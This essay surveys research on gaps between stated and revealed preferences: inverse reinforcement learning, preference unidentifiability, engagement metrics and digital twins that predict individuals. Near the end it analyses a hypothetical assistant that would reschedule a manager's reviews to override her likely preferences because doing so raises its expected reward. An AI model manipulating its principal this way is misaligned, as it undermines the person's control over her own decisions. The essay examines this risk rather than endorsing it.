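Many gaps between words and deeds involve no pretence, because the person wasn't hiding anything they knew about themselves. Psychologists call it an intention–behaviour gap when people sincerely plan something and then don't do it. The manager might promise on Monday to hold the next unsafe release, and sign it on Friday. Economists call it hypothetical bias when people say they would choose one thing in an imagined situation but choose another when the consequences are real. She might say in a training exercise that she would accept a two-month delay, then find that she won't accept a real one.

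Some inconsistency is also noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answer to an identical comparison between 6% and 20% of the time on average. They changed it less often when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same person than when the facts were evenly balanced. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over the sessions, so for them the change may have been real. Others varied in a way that looked random, and their contradictions had no hidden motive behind them. The unstable participants were also harder to predict, with error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than those of stable ones.

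People can be wrong about what drives a choice they have just made. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of imaginary emails to 50 people who handle email at work, and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. Over 750 comparisons, effort was the strongest predictor of what people chose, with a correlation of 0.597, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when asked to rank the four factors, participants put urgency first.

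The researchers then weighted the factors in three ways to predict the choices. The predictions were right 57.7% of the time with weights from people's own rankings, 58.9% with equal weights and 61.3% with weights taken from behaviour. So people's explanations of themselves predicted their choices slightly less well than equal weights did, but better than always guessing the more common answer, which was right 55.2% of the time.

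Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which seems too strong. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. Urgency may also have had opposite effects that cancelled out, since it seemed to make people want more help with routine emails and less with unusual ones, although this pattern was not statistically significant. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to send what the AI wrote. People's explanations did change notably over time. They mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the reasons they gave right after a choice, but in 66% of the reflections they wrote at the end. An AI that took the later account at face value, and then noticed that behaviour contradicted it, might suspect people of hiding their reasons when they had only remembered them poorly.

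### Past choices against written instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang gave an AI both kinds of evidence about the same people and compared the results. The 267 American participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They could refer to those choices while writing instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them. Then they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. Their bonus could depend on their own choices or on the AI's, so they had reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

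Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the later choices correctly 74% of the time from the earlier choices, 71% from the instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Compared with having no information, the full record of someone's earlier choices therefore added a little more than one correct prediction over 13 decisions. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same choices, was right 75% of the time.

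Two earlier choices from the harder questions were enough to match the written instructions. Two from easy questions, where most people pick the same lottery, raised accuracy only to 68%. This fits the manager's case, since an observer learns most from decisions that different people would make differently.

When Ellis and Huang had Claude write the instructions after looking at a participant's choices, predictions from that text were right 73% of the time, about as often as predictions from the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' own averaged 239. So the preferences could be put into words, but the participants didn't describe them well, even though they had no obvious reason to hide them.

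The experiment also tested an idea close to the central one in the argument about AI, that inconsistencies expose people. Some questions came from a family of puzzles named after the economist Maurice Allais. In these puzzles, a person might prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80% chance of a larger one. If both chances fall to a quarter of their original values, she chooses between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, her preference should stay the same, but many people switch to the larger prize. In four opportunities, 75% of the participants showed an effect of this kind at least once.

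People who showed more of these effects were harder to predict, so their inconsistency gave the AI no advantage. Each additional effect went with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points when the AI predicted from instructions and 2.6 points when it predicted from choices. The drop may have been smaller with choices because someone with complicated attitudes to risk can act on them without being able to describe them. Each person's record covered only choices about money in 13 lotteries, far less than the data behind some digital twins, so a richer record might reveal patterns that this one didn't.

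Results varied widely between participants. Past choices gave better predictions for 46% of them and written instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Participants could not tell which source predicted their choices better. Among those for whom one source was better, 56% picked it when choosing a source for an AI acting on their behalf, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most chose the source they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their choices were sensible given their mistaken beliefs.

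The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the two models handled conflicts differently. When the AI had both a person's instructions and their past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference. How an AI interprets a gap between words and deeds may therefore depend partly on its developer.

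### Why clicks can mislead

Unlike lottery choices, much of the behavior that software records is not deliberate. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24 who wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. The users blamed the ranking of the feed. When they put together a feed for an imaginary person, they picked better sources than an engagement-driven feed offered. The researchers had left out four people who showed no gap, so the study can't show how common such gaps are.

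Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to explain how this can happen even when a platform's only goal is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may love them and want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would more likely have wanted a refill.

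In the model, a user looks at one item after another, and two parts of her mind share control. The impulsive part reacts only to the current item. With probability p the item tempts it, and she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether to stay. The reflective part gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. Each item takes time she could have spent on something else, which is worth W to her.

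A session then has two phases. While she is interested, she looks at 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After her interest has run out, impulse keeps her there for another p/(1−p) items on average, and each of those costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

Session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Net value to her = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the net value would be negative, her reflective part doesn't open the app at all. The platform can measure the session length but not the value. With v = 2 and W = 1, four versions of a feed would work out like this:

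| Feed | q | p | Average items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As tempting as she will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third feeds produce the same average session, but one is worth four times as much to her as the other. A platform that compared them by session length would rate them equally. If it kept making the feed more tempting, her average session would keep growing until it reached ten items, when the feed would be worth nothing to her. If the platform then made it one step more tempting, she would quit, and its data would show a very engaged user leaving suddenly.

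In the model, a moderate amount of temptation can leave the user better off if more tempting items are also better. Suppose v rises from 2 to 2.8 as p goes from 0 to 1. Her net value then peaks at 6 when p is 0.5, above the original 5, and falls after that.

The model is theoretical, so it does not show how many real sessions are like chips and how many are like salad. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective part's preferences as the person's actual ones, a judgment that someone could reject. A person who says she regrets an evening of videos may have enjoyed it and feel that she ought to regret it. But anyone who counts impulse as part of what she wants still has to decide how much it counts, and can't determine that from the length of the session.

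An observer could learn more from her decision to open the app, since in the model the reflective part alone makes it. This again means comparing what she does under different conditions, when temptation is in front of her and when it isn't. A platform could still predict her next click or lengthen her sessions while being entirely wrong about what she wants.

### Are deeds the better guide?

Many people would still trust the manager's approval log over her slogan, because signing an approval has consequences for her and repeating the slogan has almost none. Experiments by Jordan and colleagues suggest that condemning unsafe releases earns her credit whether or not she blocks any. People who aren't seeking credit may still describe themselves inaccurately. Both of the 2026 comparisons favoured behaviour over self-description, and neither result depends on assuming that people were dishonest.

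The advantage was small, though, at 3 percentage points for lotteries and 3.6 for emails. Both comparisons also measured success by how well they predicted further choices of the same kind, which is the right test for a forecaster but naturally favours past choices. Neither tested whether the person would stand by the predicted choice on reflection. People usually suspect hypocrisy when someone favours the present or wants to look good, but Ellis and Huang point out that the comparison gets harder in those situations because it is unclear which preferences are the true ones.

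The manager's past decisions predict her next one very well as long as the circumstances are similar. After one approval near a deadline, the observer in the Bayesian example should put the probability of another at 0.90, and learning her motive would move that only to somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95. If the company lifts the deadline, he should put the probability of a refusal at 0.35. Learning her motive would now change his estimate much more, to 0.10 if she doesn't value safety or 0.80 if she values it but yields to pressure. He can't determine which of those two figures to use from a log that contains only approvals from the last week before a release.

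## Can motives be recovered from behaviour at all?

The observer in the last example was stuck because his log covered only the final week before each release. Suppose he had a complete log, showing what the manager would do in every situation she could face, including when she has no deadline, when the chief executive is on leave, and when nobody will ever hear what she decided. Whether he could then work out why she approves releases depends on what he assumes about her mistakes. Computer scientists have studied this problem since 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first formal treatment.

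### From actions to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the software learns by trial and error which policy collects the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced, the software starts with the policy, or a sample of it, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

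Inferring a reward function from behaviour helps when nobody can write the function down. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a Google Maps project as the largest published application they know of. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

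To work backwards, the software needs a behavioural model, a rule for how rewards lead to actions. If the rule were that people always take the best action, a single slip would rule out the true reward function. Researchers therefore usually assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

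P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, including later rewards, which usually count for less the longer they take to arrive. The sum runs over all the actions a′ the person could take. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

Suppose approving is worth 1 more to the manager than refusing when a deadline is near. She then approves 73% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 3. An observer who sees her approve 95% of the time can't tell whether β is 3 and the difference in value is 1, or β is 1 and the difference is 3. This doesn't matter much, because multiplying all her values by three doesn't change how she ranks the options.

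*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another ambiguity that no amount of data removes. An observer can add a bonus to the manager's reward for entering a situation and subtract it, adjusted for the delay, when she leaves, without changing any of her choices. This ambiguity is harmless too, because reward functions that differ only in these ways rank every possible policy in the same order, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. If the manager is noisily rational, and the observer knows how much she discounts the future and what her actions lead to, a complete record of her behaviour reveals what she would rather do.

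A lot then depends on where the noise comes from. Rawat and Rust derive the same formula for a person who makes no mistakes but responds to considerations the observer can't see, so her choices look partly random from outside. If the manager refuses 5% of the time near a deadline, she may occasionally slip, or she may always choose correctly and occasionally have a reason that isn't in the log.

### Any motive fits any behaviour

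People often make systematic mistakes, such as always underestimating how long a task will take. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore ask what an observer can learn without assuming noisy rationality. They describe a person as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to work out both p and R.

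Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one such planner produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. An observer who sees only the policy is like someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten. The first number could be anything unless something restricts the second.

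Three of the fitting pairs are degenerate, meaning they match the behaviour perfectly but explain nothing. The table applies these three pairs and two others to the manager. The numbers in it are her rewards for each decision.

| Explanation | Date near: approve | Date near: send back | Date far: approve | Date far: send back | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does the same whatever she wants |
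| Greedy planner, reward read off the policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest number |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest number |
| Values safety, yields to pressure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Highest when the date is far off, lowest when it is near |
| Mirror image of "values safety" | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Lowest when the date is far off, highest when it is near |

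With the indifferent planner, the manager wants nothing and her decisions are like reflexes. With the greedy planner, she wants exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. Approving releases in the last week is a goal in itself, and so is sending them back in the spring. With the anti-greedy planner, she always picks the option she likes least. In the mirror-image explanation, she wants unsafe releases to go out and gets her way only when a deadline is close.

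All five rows give the same decision in every situation, so an observer can't tell them apart even from the complete log. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly and would learn nothing more from watching. The observer could therefore predict every decision and still not know the motive. The fruit shopper's case was different, because a third trip would have ruled out some of the utility functions that fitted her first two.

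The theorem also explains why the Bayesian observer's conclusions depended so heavily on how he expected each kind of manager to act without a deadline, since those expectations were assumptions about planners.

How much this matters depends on what the observer is trying to do. An assistant that tries to serve the manager needs to know what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if the reward function could be anything, then whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible. A forecaster doesn't have this problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that someone who only wants to imitate a person's behaviour doesn't need the inferred preferences to match that person's real intentions.

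### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Nobody would believe the anti-greedy account of the manager, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to remove it. Scientists use that preference all the time, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

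1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can get the policy from it by running the planner on the reward function. That takes one short instruction, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Each degenerate pair is the policy plus a few short instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then take the highest number".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
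4. A believable pair is longer, because it has to include facts about the person's biases that the policy alone doesn't settle.

They offer evidence for the last step but no proof. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of every such effect. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational. Judgments vary between cultures, and in a 1974 study of the Allais puzzle, some participants changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. This disagreement suggests that the line between a preference and a mistake is hard to calculate from behaviour.

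Someone who rejects that step would still have to deal with the opposite explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra characters, so even if "values safety, yields to pressure" were the simplest explanation, its exact opposite would be almost as simple.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the believable explanation is only one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, like reversing a sign or picking the largest number, have short programs. This seems fair, because a language designed to favour one answer would already contain the assumption the observer hoped to avoid.

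### What a motive adds when the record is short

A real observer never has a person's complete policy, but sees her choices in a few situations and has to forecast the rest. An account of what she wants may carry over to new conditions better than a list of what she did. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to show how people would respond to a lower one. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated other rates. They found that cutting the tax on new cars while raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, bring in more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Because this result is simulated, it depends on how accurate the estimated preferences are.

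Similarly, if the manager's company started paying a bonus for every serious defect caught before release, the rule "she approves when the date is near" would not help an observer predict how she would respond. An observer who knew she approved releases for fear of losing her job could at least start to work it out.

Even a known motive may not be enough in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an observer who watches a competent AI system whose goal is known. In their example, the system chooses between two treatments and tries to get the best average result. The observer knows how often each treatment works and how the results go together with blood pressure. The system then has to treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit everything the observer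 has seen, but they imply different success rates:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the observed data, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| With blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

The system would choose treatment 1 if it believed the first model and treatment 0 if it believed the second. The observer doesn't know which model it believes, as with the shopper who had heard a rumour about the apples. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes still rule out some decisions, especially if the new condition was already common in the old data. Their results assume that the system chooses the best action given its beliefs. People often don't, which makes their behaviour in new situations harder to predict.

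### The assumptions people share

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that motives are unknowable. People judge each other's motives all the time, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. If the manager signs a release at midnight after a call from the chief executive, most people would say that she gave in to pressure, not that she likes approving releases at midnight.

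An AI could use the same assumptions if its developers built them in. A language model could probably also learn many of them from what people write about each other. It would then interpret the manager roughly as an ordinary person would, and make the same mistakes about her.

Even with shared assumptions, the same behaviour can fit opposite motives. In another of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that loses only if he has four tens. He has been betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want the money and think four tens are unlikely, or she may be in love with Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he has them, and want to flatter him by letting him win. To tell these motives apart, an observer could see what she does when she knows Bob's cards, or look at how she reached her decision, if the observer knew what the parts of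 her reasoning referred to.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) turned such assumptions into a program that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from how simulated people move around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. These people may have false beliefs about which places are open, and they may discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, dividing a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant.

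With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so someone who discounts this way would take $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now, and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person would plan to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day came, they would take the $100.

One of the simulated people, also called Alice, takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a closer branch. The program infers that she preferred the café from a distance and didn't foresee that she would prefer the donuts once she was near them. Another, Beth, has similar preferences but does foresee this, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

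The program starts with many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. In one test, its data showed the same person eating at the donut shop twice and reaching the café once, by the long route. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, because the detour suggested an attempt to avoid temptation. A version that did not model temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% said the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so their answers were also compatible with an even split.

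The manager could make a similar detour by handing her veto to a colleague months before the release date. This would suggest that she values safety and expects her resolve to weaken, although it would also impress customers.

Evans and colleagues left out the degenerate pairs. None of their simulated people deliberately picks the worst option, and their program can't identify a bias they didn't include. When human judges had less background information, they also suggested explanations other than temptation. Some thought the person who took the long route was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. In that test, both the judges and the program rated false beliefs and simple preferences as more plausible than temptation. The paper also gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about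 what this person values.

### When irrationality helps the observer

The argument about AI treats inconsistency as a clue to motives, and this has theoretical support. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared how much an observer can learn from rational and irrational people. It used simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check the observer's conclusions. Each irrational person had a single kind of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism or random error, and the observer knew which.

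In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, every kind of irrationality tested except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational person.

A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver who planned far ahead merged between two other cars however much she cared about speed. A short-sighted driver did the same unless she cared a great deal about speed, in which case she went off the road to overtake. An observer that started with four possible reward functions learned almost nothing from the far-sighted driver, but the most short-sighted one gave it about as much information as ruling out two of the four would have.

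Random errors can help in the same way. A perfectly rational manager would always approve, whether she valued approving 1 unit more than refusing or 3 units more. A noisily rational manager with β = 1 would approve 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an observer could infer how strongly she preferred approving from how often she refused.

All of this requires the right model of the person. When the simulated people had systematic biases but the observer assumed they were rational apart from random errors, the resulting inferences could be worse than the observer's starting probabilities. In one example, a walker who plans only a few steps ahead goes for a small reward nearby because she doesn't consider a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes she considered both will conclude that the larger one isn't worth much more to her.

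The model doesn't have to be perfect, though. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the type of bias but not its strength often gave better results than assuming noisy rationality. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another gave better results than that assumption.

This supports the premise that divergences identify motives, but only for an observer who already knows roughly what kinds of mistakes the person makes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the observer can't learn this from the person's behaviour alone. A capable AI might learn it from psychology, or from watching people whose goals are obvious. In the lottery experiment, though, the more inconsistent people were harder for Claude to predict.

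### How small errors can become large ones

Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that an observer with a slightly wrong model of a person will still infer roughly the right reward function, and they find very few. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. At 0.5 the two have almost nothing in common. If the observer assumes a discount rate even slightly different from the person's real one, the error in the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to. A wrong value for β does no harm.

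An example shows why the discount rate matters so much. Suppose the manager gains 990 in reward by approving an unfinished release now and loses 1,000 a month later, when the complaints arrive. If she multiplies next month's rewards by 0.99, the loss counts as 990 and cancels the gain. An observer who assumes this rate can add both numbers to her reward function or leave them out without changing any choice he predicts. If her real rate is 0.98, the loss counts as only 980 and she gains 10 by approving. If both numbers were a thousand times larger, she would gain 10,000, which could outweigh everything else she cares about.

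Errors in estimating the policy can be just as damaging. Someone who slightly prefers approving might approve 51% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference 49%. An observer who has seen only a few dozen decisions could easily confuse the two. Skalse and Abate prove that for a wide class of behavioural models, including noisy rationality, even a tiny error in the estimated policy can accompany a large error in the inferred reward function.

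These are worst cases, so they don't show that a small mistake usually causes a large error. Chan and colleagues measured average performance in simulations and found that approximate models often did well. Skalse and Abate add that an observer might avoid the worst cases by considering only a limited set of reward functions, as long as the true one is among them. In practice, an AI could guess the manager's motives well without any way of knowing how good its guess was.

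The person may also change while the observer is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model people's uncertainty and errors, including the one by Evans and colleagues, assume a policy that stays fixed over time. But if one of the manager's late approvals led to a serious accident, she could become much stricter the following year. An observer who pooled the data from both years would then get an estimate of her strictness that was wrong for each.

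### Manipulation as overriding a preference

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and reward functions to define manipulation. They begin with a mistake that software can already make. The software shows people a manipulative advertisement, and when they buy the product, the software infers that they really like it.

A policy covers every situation, including those in which someone is manipulating the person. Take the assistant that schedules the manager's reviews. If it leaves the dates alone, she refuses unsafe releases, and if it moves the reviews to the last day, she approves them. Three kinds of planner–reward pair fit this behaviour:

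- She is rational throughout, but what she wants depends on the schedule: safety with early reviews and punctuality with late ones.
- Her wants change in the same way, but late reviews stop her from planning, and by coincidence she still does what she then wants.
- She wants safety throughout, and late reviews make her act against it.

If the assistant knew her full policy, it could look up which schedule leads to an approval, and none of these explanations would change the answer. But they matter for deciding whether the assistant has wronged her. By the paper's definition, an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret. Regret is the difference between the best result the AI could have brought about and the one it did, both measured by her reward function.

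Suppose ten unsafe releases come up. If she wants safety throughout and stopping each release is worth 1 to her, early reviews give her 10 and late reviews give her 0, so moving the reviews has a regret of 10. If she instead wants punctuality once the reviews are late, and each on-time release is worth 1, both schedules give her 10 and the regret is zero. So whether the assistant has overridden her depends on her reward function, which we can't determine from her behaviour.

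The definition also lacks a neutral baseline. An AI that could have made her perfectly rational but didn't would count as overriding her too. And the definition depends only on results, not on whether the influence bypassed her reasoning. A drug that made her refuse every unsafe release would produce no regret if she wanted safety. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas like mental integrity and self-determination.

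They also show that an AI designed to satisfy a person's preferences could have a reason to override them. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the manager wants safety throughout, and that leaving her alone is worth 10 whichever explanation is right. Moving the reviews would be worth 8 if she wants safety, and 100 if late reviews make her want punctuality, because punctuality is easy to deliver. The expected value of moving them is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 100 = 12.6, which is more than 10. An assistant that maximised expected reward would therefore move the reviews, even though it thought she almost certainly didn't want that, unless something else stopped it, such as a rule that it must defer to her instructions.

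## How accurately can AI predict what a particular person will do?

Predicting the manager's decisions doesn't require knowing her motives, because very different explanations of her behaviour lead to the same predictions. Since 2024, many researchers have measured how accurate such predictions are with digital twins. A digital twin is a language model that is given data about a real person, such as an interview or a long questionnaire, and asked to answer new questions as that person would. The researchers ask the person the same questions and compare the answers.

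### The headline results

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each transcript and acted as that person's "twin", answering the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, in their place. In the first version of the study, the twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers when they took the survey again two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts the figure at about 70% for twins given only demographic facts.

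In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and other topics, which took each person about two and a half hours. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini most of each person's answers and had it predict how that person had behaved in 17 other tasks, nearly all of them classic experiments on biases in judgment. Its predictions were 71.7% accurate. When the participants repeated the tasks a few weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the model was 88% as accurate as the participants themselves.

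Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained one model on many people's choices instead of describing one person to it. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on records of psychology experiments. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these records contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice. Binz and colleagues reported better predictions both for people left out of the training and for new experiments.

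*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's outputs can't show that a system works the way people do. Neither objection would reassure someone who fears being predicted, because a system can predict what people will do without thinking as they do.

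*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur's predictions on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a sorting rule that keeps changing. Centaur's training did not include this test, and a model designed for it predicted people's choices better. When Centaur took the test itself, it stuck to outdated rules far more often than people do. A model that predicts well mainly on the kinds of task it was trained on would be less of a threat in unfamiliar situations.

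### How to score well while ignoring the person

Park and colleagues have since rerun their study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Twins given both a person's interview and their other survey answers matched the person's answer on 72.8% of the questions, while people matched their own earlier answers on 79.5% when retested. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample would have been right 59.3% of the time, even though this method makes the same prediction for every participant. That accuracy is 75% of the retest figure, so a score of 85% on such a scale is much less impressive than it sounds.

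The Twin-2K-500 measure has a similar problem, because it gives credit for near misses. On a scale from 0 to 100, a prediction that is 20 points off counts as 80% accurate. Suppose four managers rate how likely they would be to approve a release with an open safety finding in the last week, and two forecasters try to predict their ratings:

| | Her rating | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
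| First manager | 85 | 60 | 65 |
| Second manager | 65 | 60 | 45 |
| Third manager | 55 | 60 | 35 |
| Fourth manager | 35 | 60 | 15 |
| Average accuracy | | 85% | 80% |

Suppose Forecast A predicts the average rating for every manager, while Forecast B gets every difference between the managers right but is always 20 points too low. Forecast A scores higher, but only Forecast B would help someone choosing which manager to approach with a dangerous release.

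Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use the average answer to each question, which they call the item mean, as a baseline. They found 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of people. Only six checked the predictions against each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six compared the predictions with the item mean. When Ahn and colleagues did so on four public data sets, the item mean beat the model on all of them, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On the Twin-2K-500 tasks, the item mean scored 75.6% and the twins scored 72.7%.

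The baseline works only for questions that other people have already answered, whereas a twin can also answer new ones.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

Ahn and colleagues test how much a forecaster can predict about individuals by looking only at each person's deviation from the average answer to each question. Part of this deviation is stable, and part is noise that would differ on another day.

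Suppose the first manager, who gave a rating of 85, answers the same question a month later and says 75. If her two answers scatter evenly around her usual view, that view is 80, which is 20 points above the average of 60. Suppose also that she tends to answer 4 points above average whatever the question. Then her first answer splits up like this:

85 = 60 (item mean) + 4 (her general tendency) + 16 (her view on this question) + 5 (noise)

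Two answers from one person are far too few to separate noise from stable differences reliably, so Ahn and colleagues estimated the split from 2,057 Twin-2K-500 participants who had answered 49 questions twice. Noise accounted for 38.8% of the variance in deviations and the stable part for 61.2%. Most of the stable part, 54.8 percentage points, was specific to the question, and only 6.4 points came from people's general tendencies. The differences between people are therefore real and fairly lasting, but most are specific to particular questions, and a general description of someone's character leaves those out.

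The twins captured little of this. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the variance in people's deviations the predictions explained:

| Data | Model | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% |
| 19 new studies with Twin-2K-500 participants | GPT-4.1 | 4.4% |
| Survey on the 2016 US election | GPT-3 | 10.8% |
| Held-out studies from a set of 210 experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 1.8% |

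Although these numbers are small, the twins had picked up something about the individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions in the second row to other participants 10,000 times, the figure never rose above 0.04%. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, the twins recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of the part of their answers specific to each question. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of that question-specific part.

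More data about the person helped only somewhat. In the 19 new studies, the variance explained rose from 0.1% with no information to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the person's full record. Fine-tuning, or further training on human answers, increased the spread of the model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the fine-tuned model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as before, so it was worse at predicting how a particular person's answers would vary from question to question.

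### Several tests with the same result

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the project that produced the 19 studies. Each twin received about 128,000 characters of its human counterpart's answers, and both then took part in the same new studies. *Who are you?* (2026) reports an average correlation between twins and people of 0.20 across 164 outcomes, only modestly better than a model with no personal data. If answers followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.20 would let a forecaster correctly say which of two people would give the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

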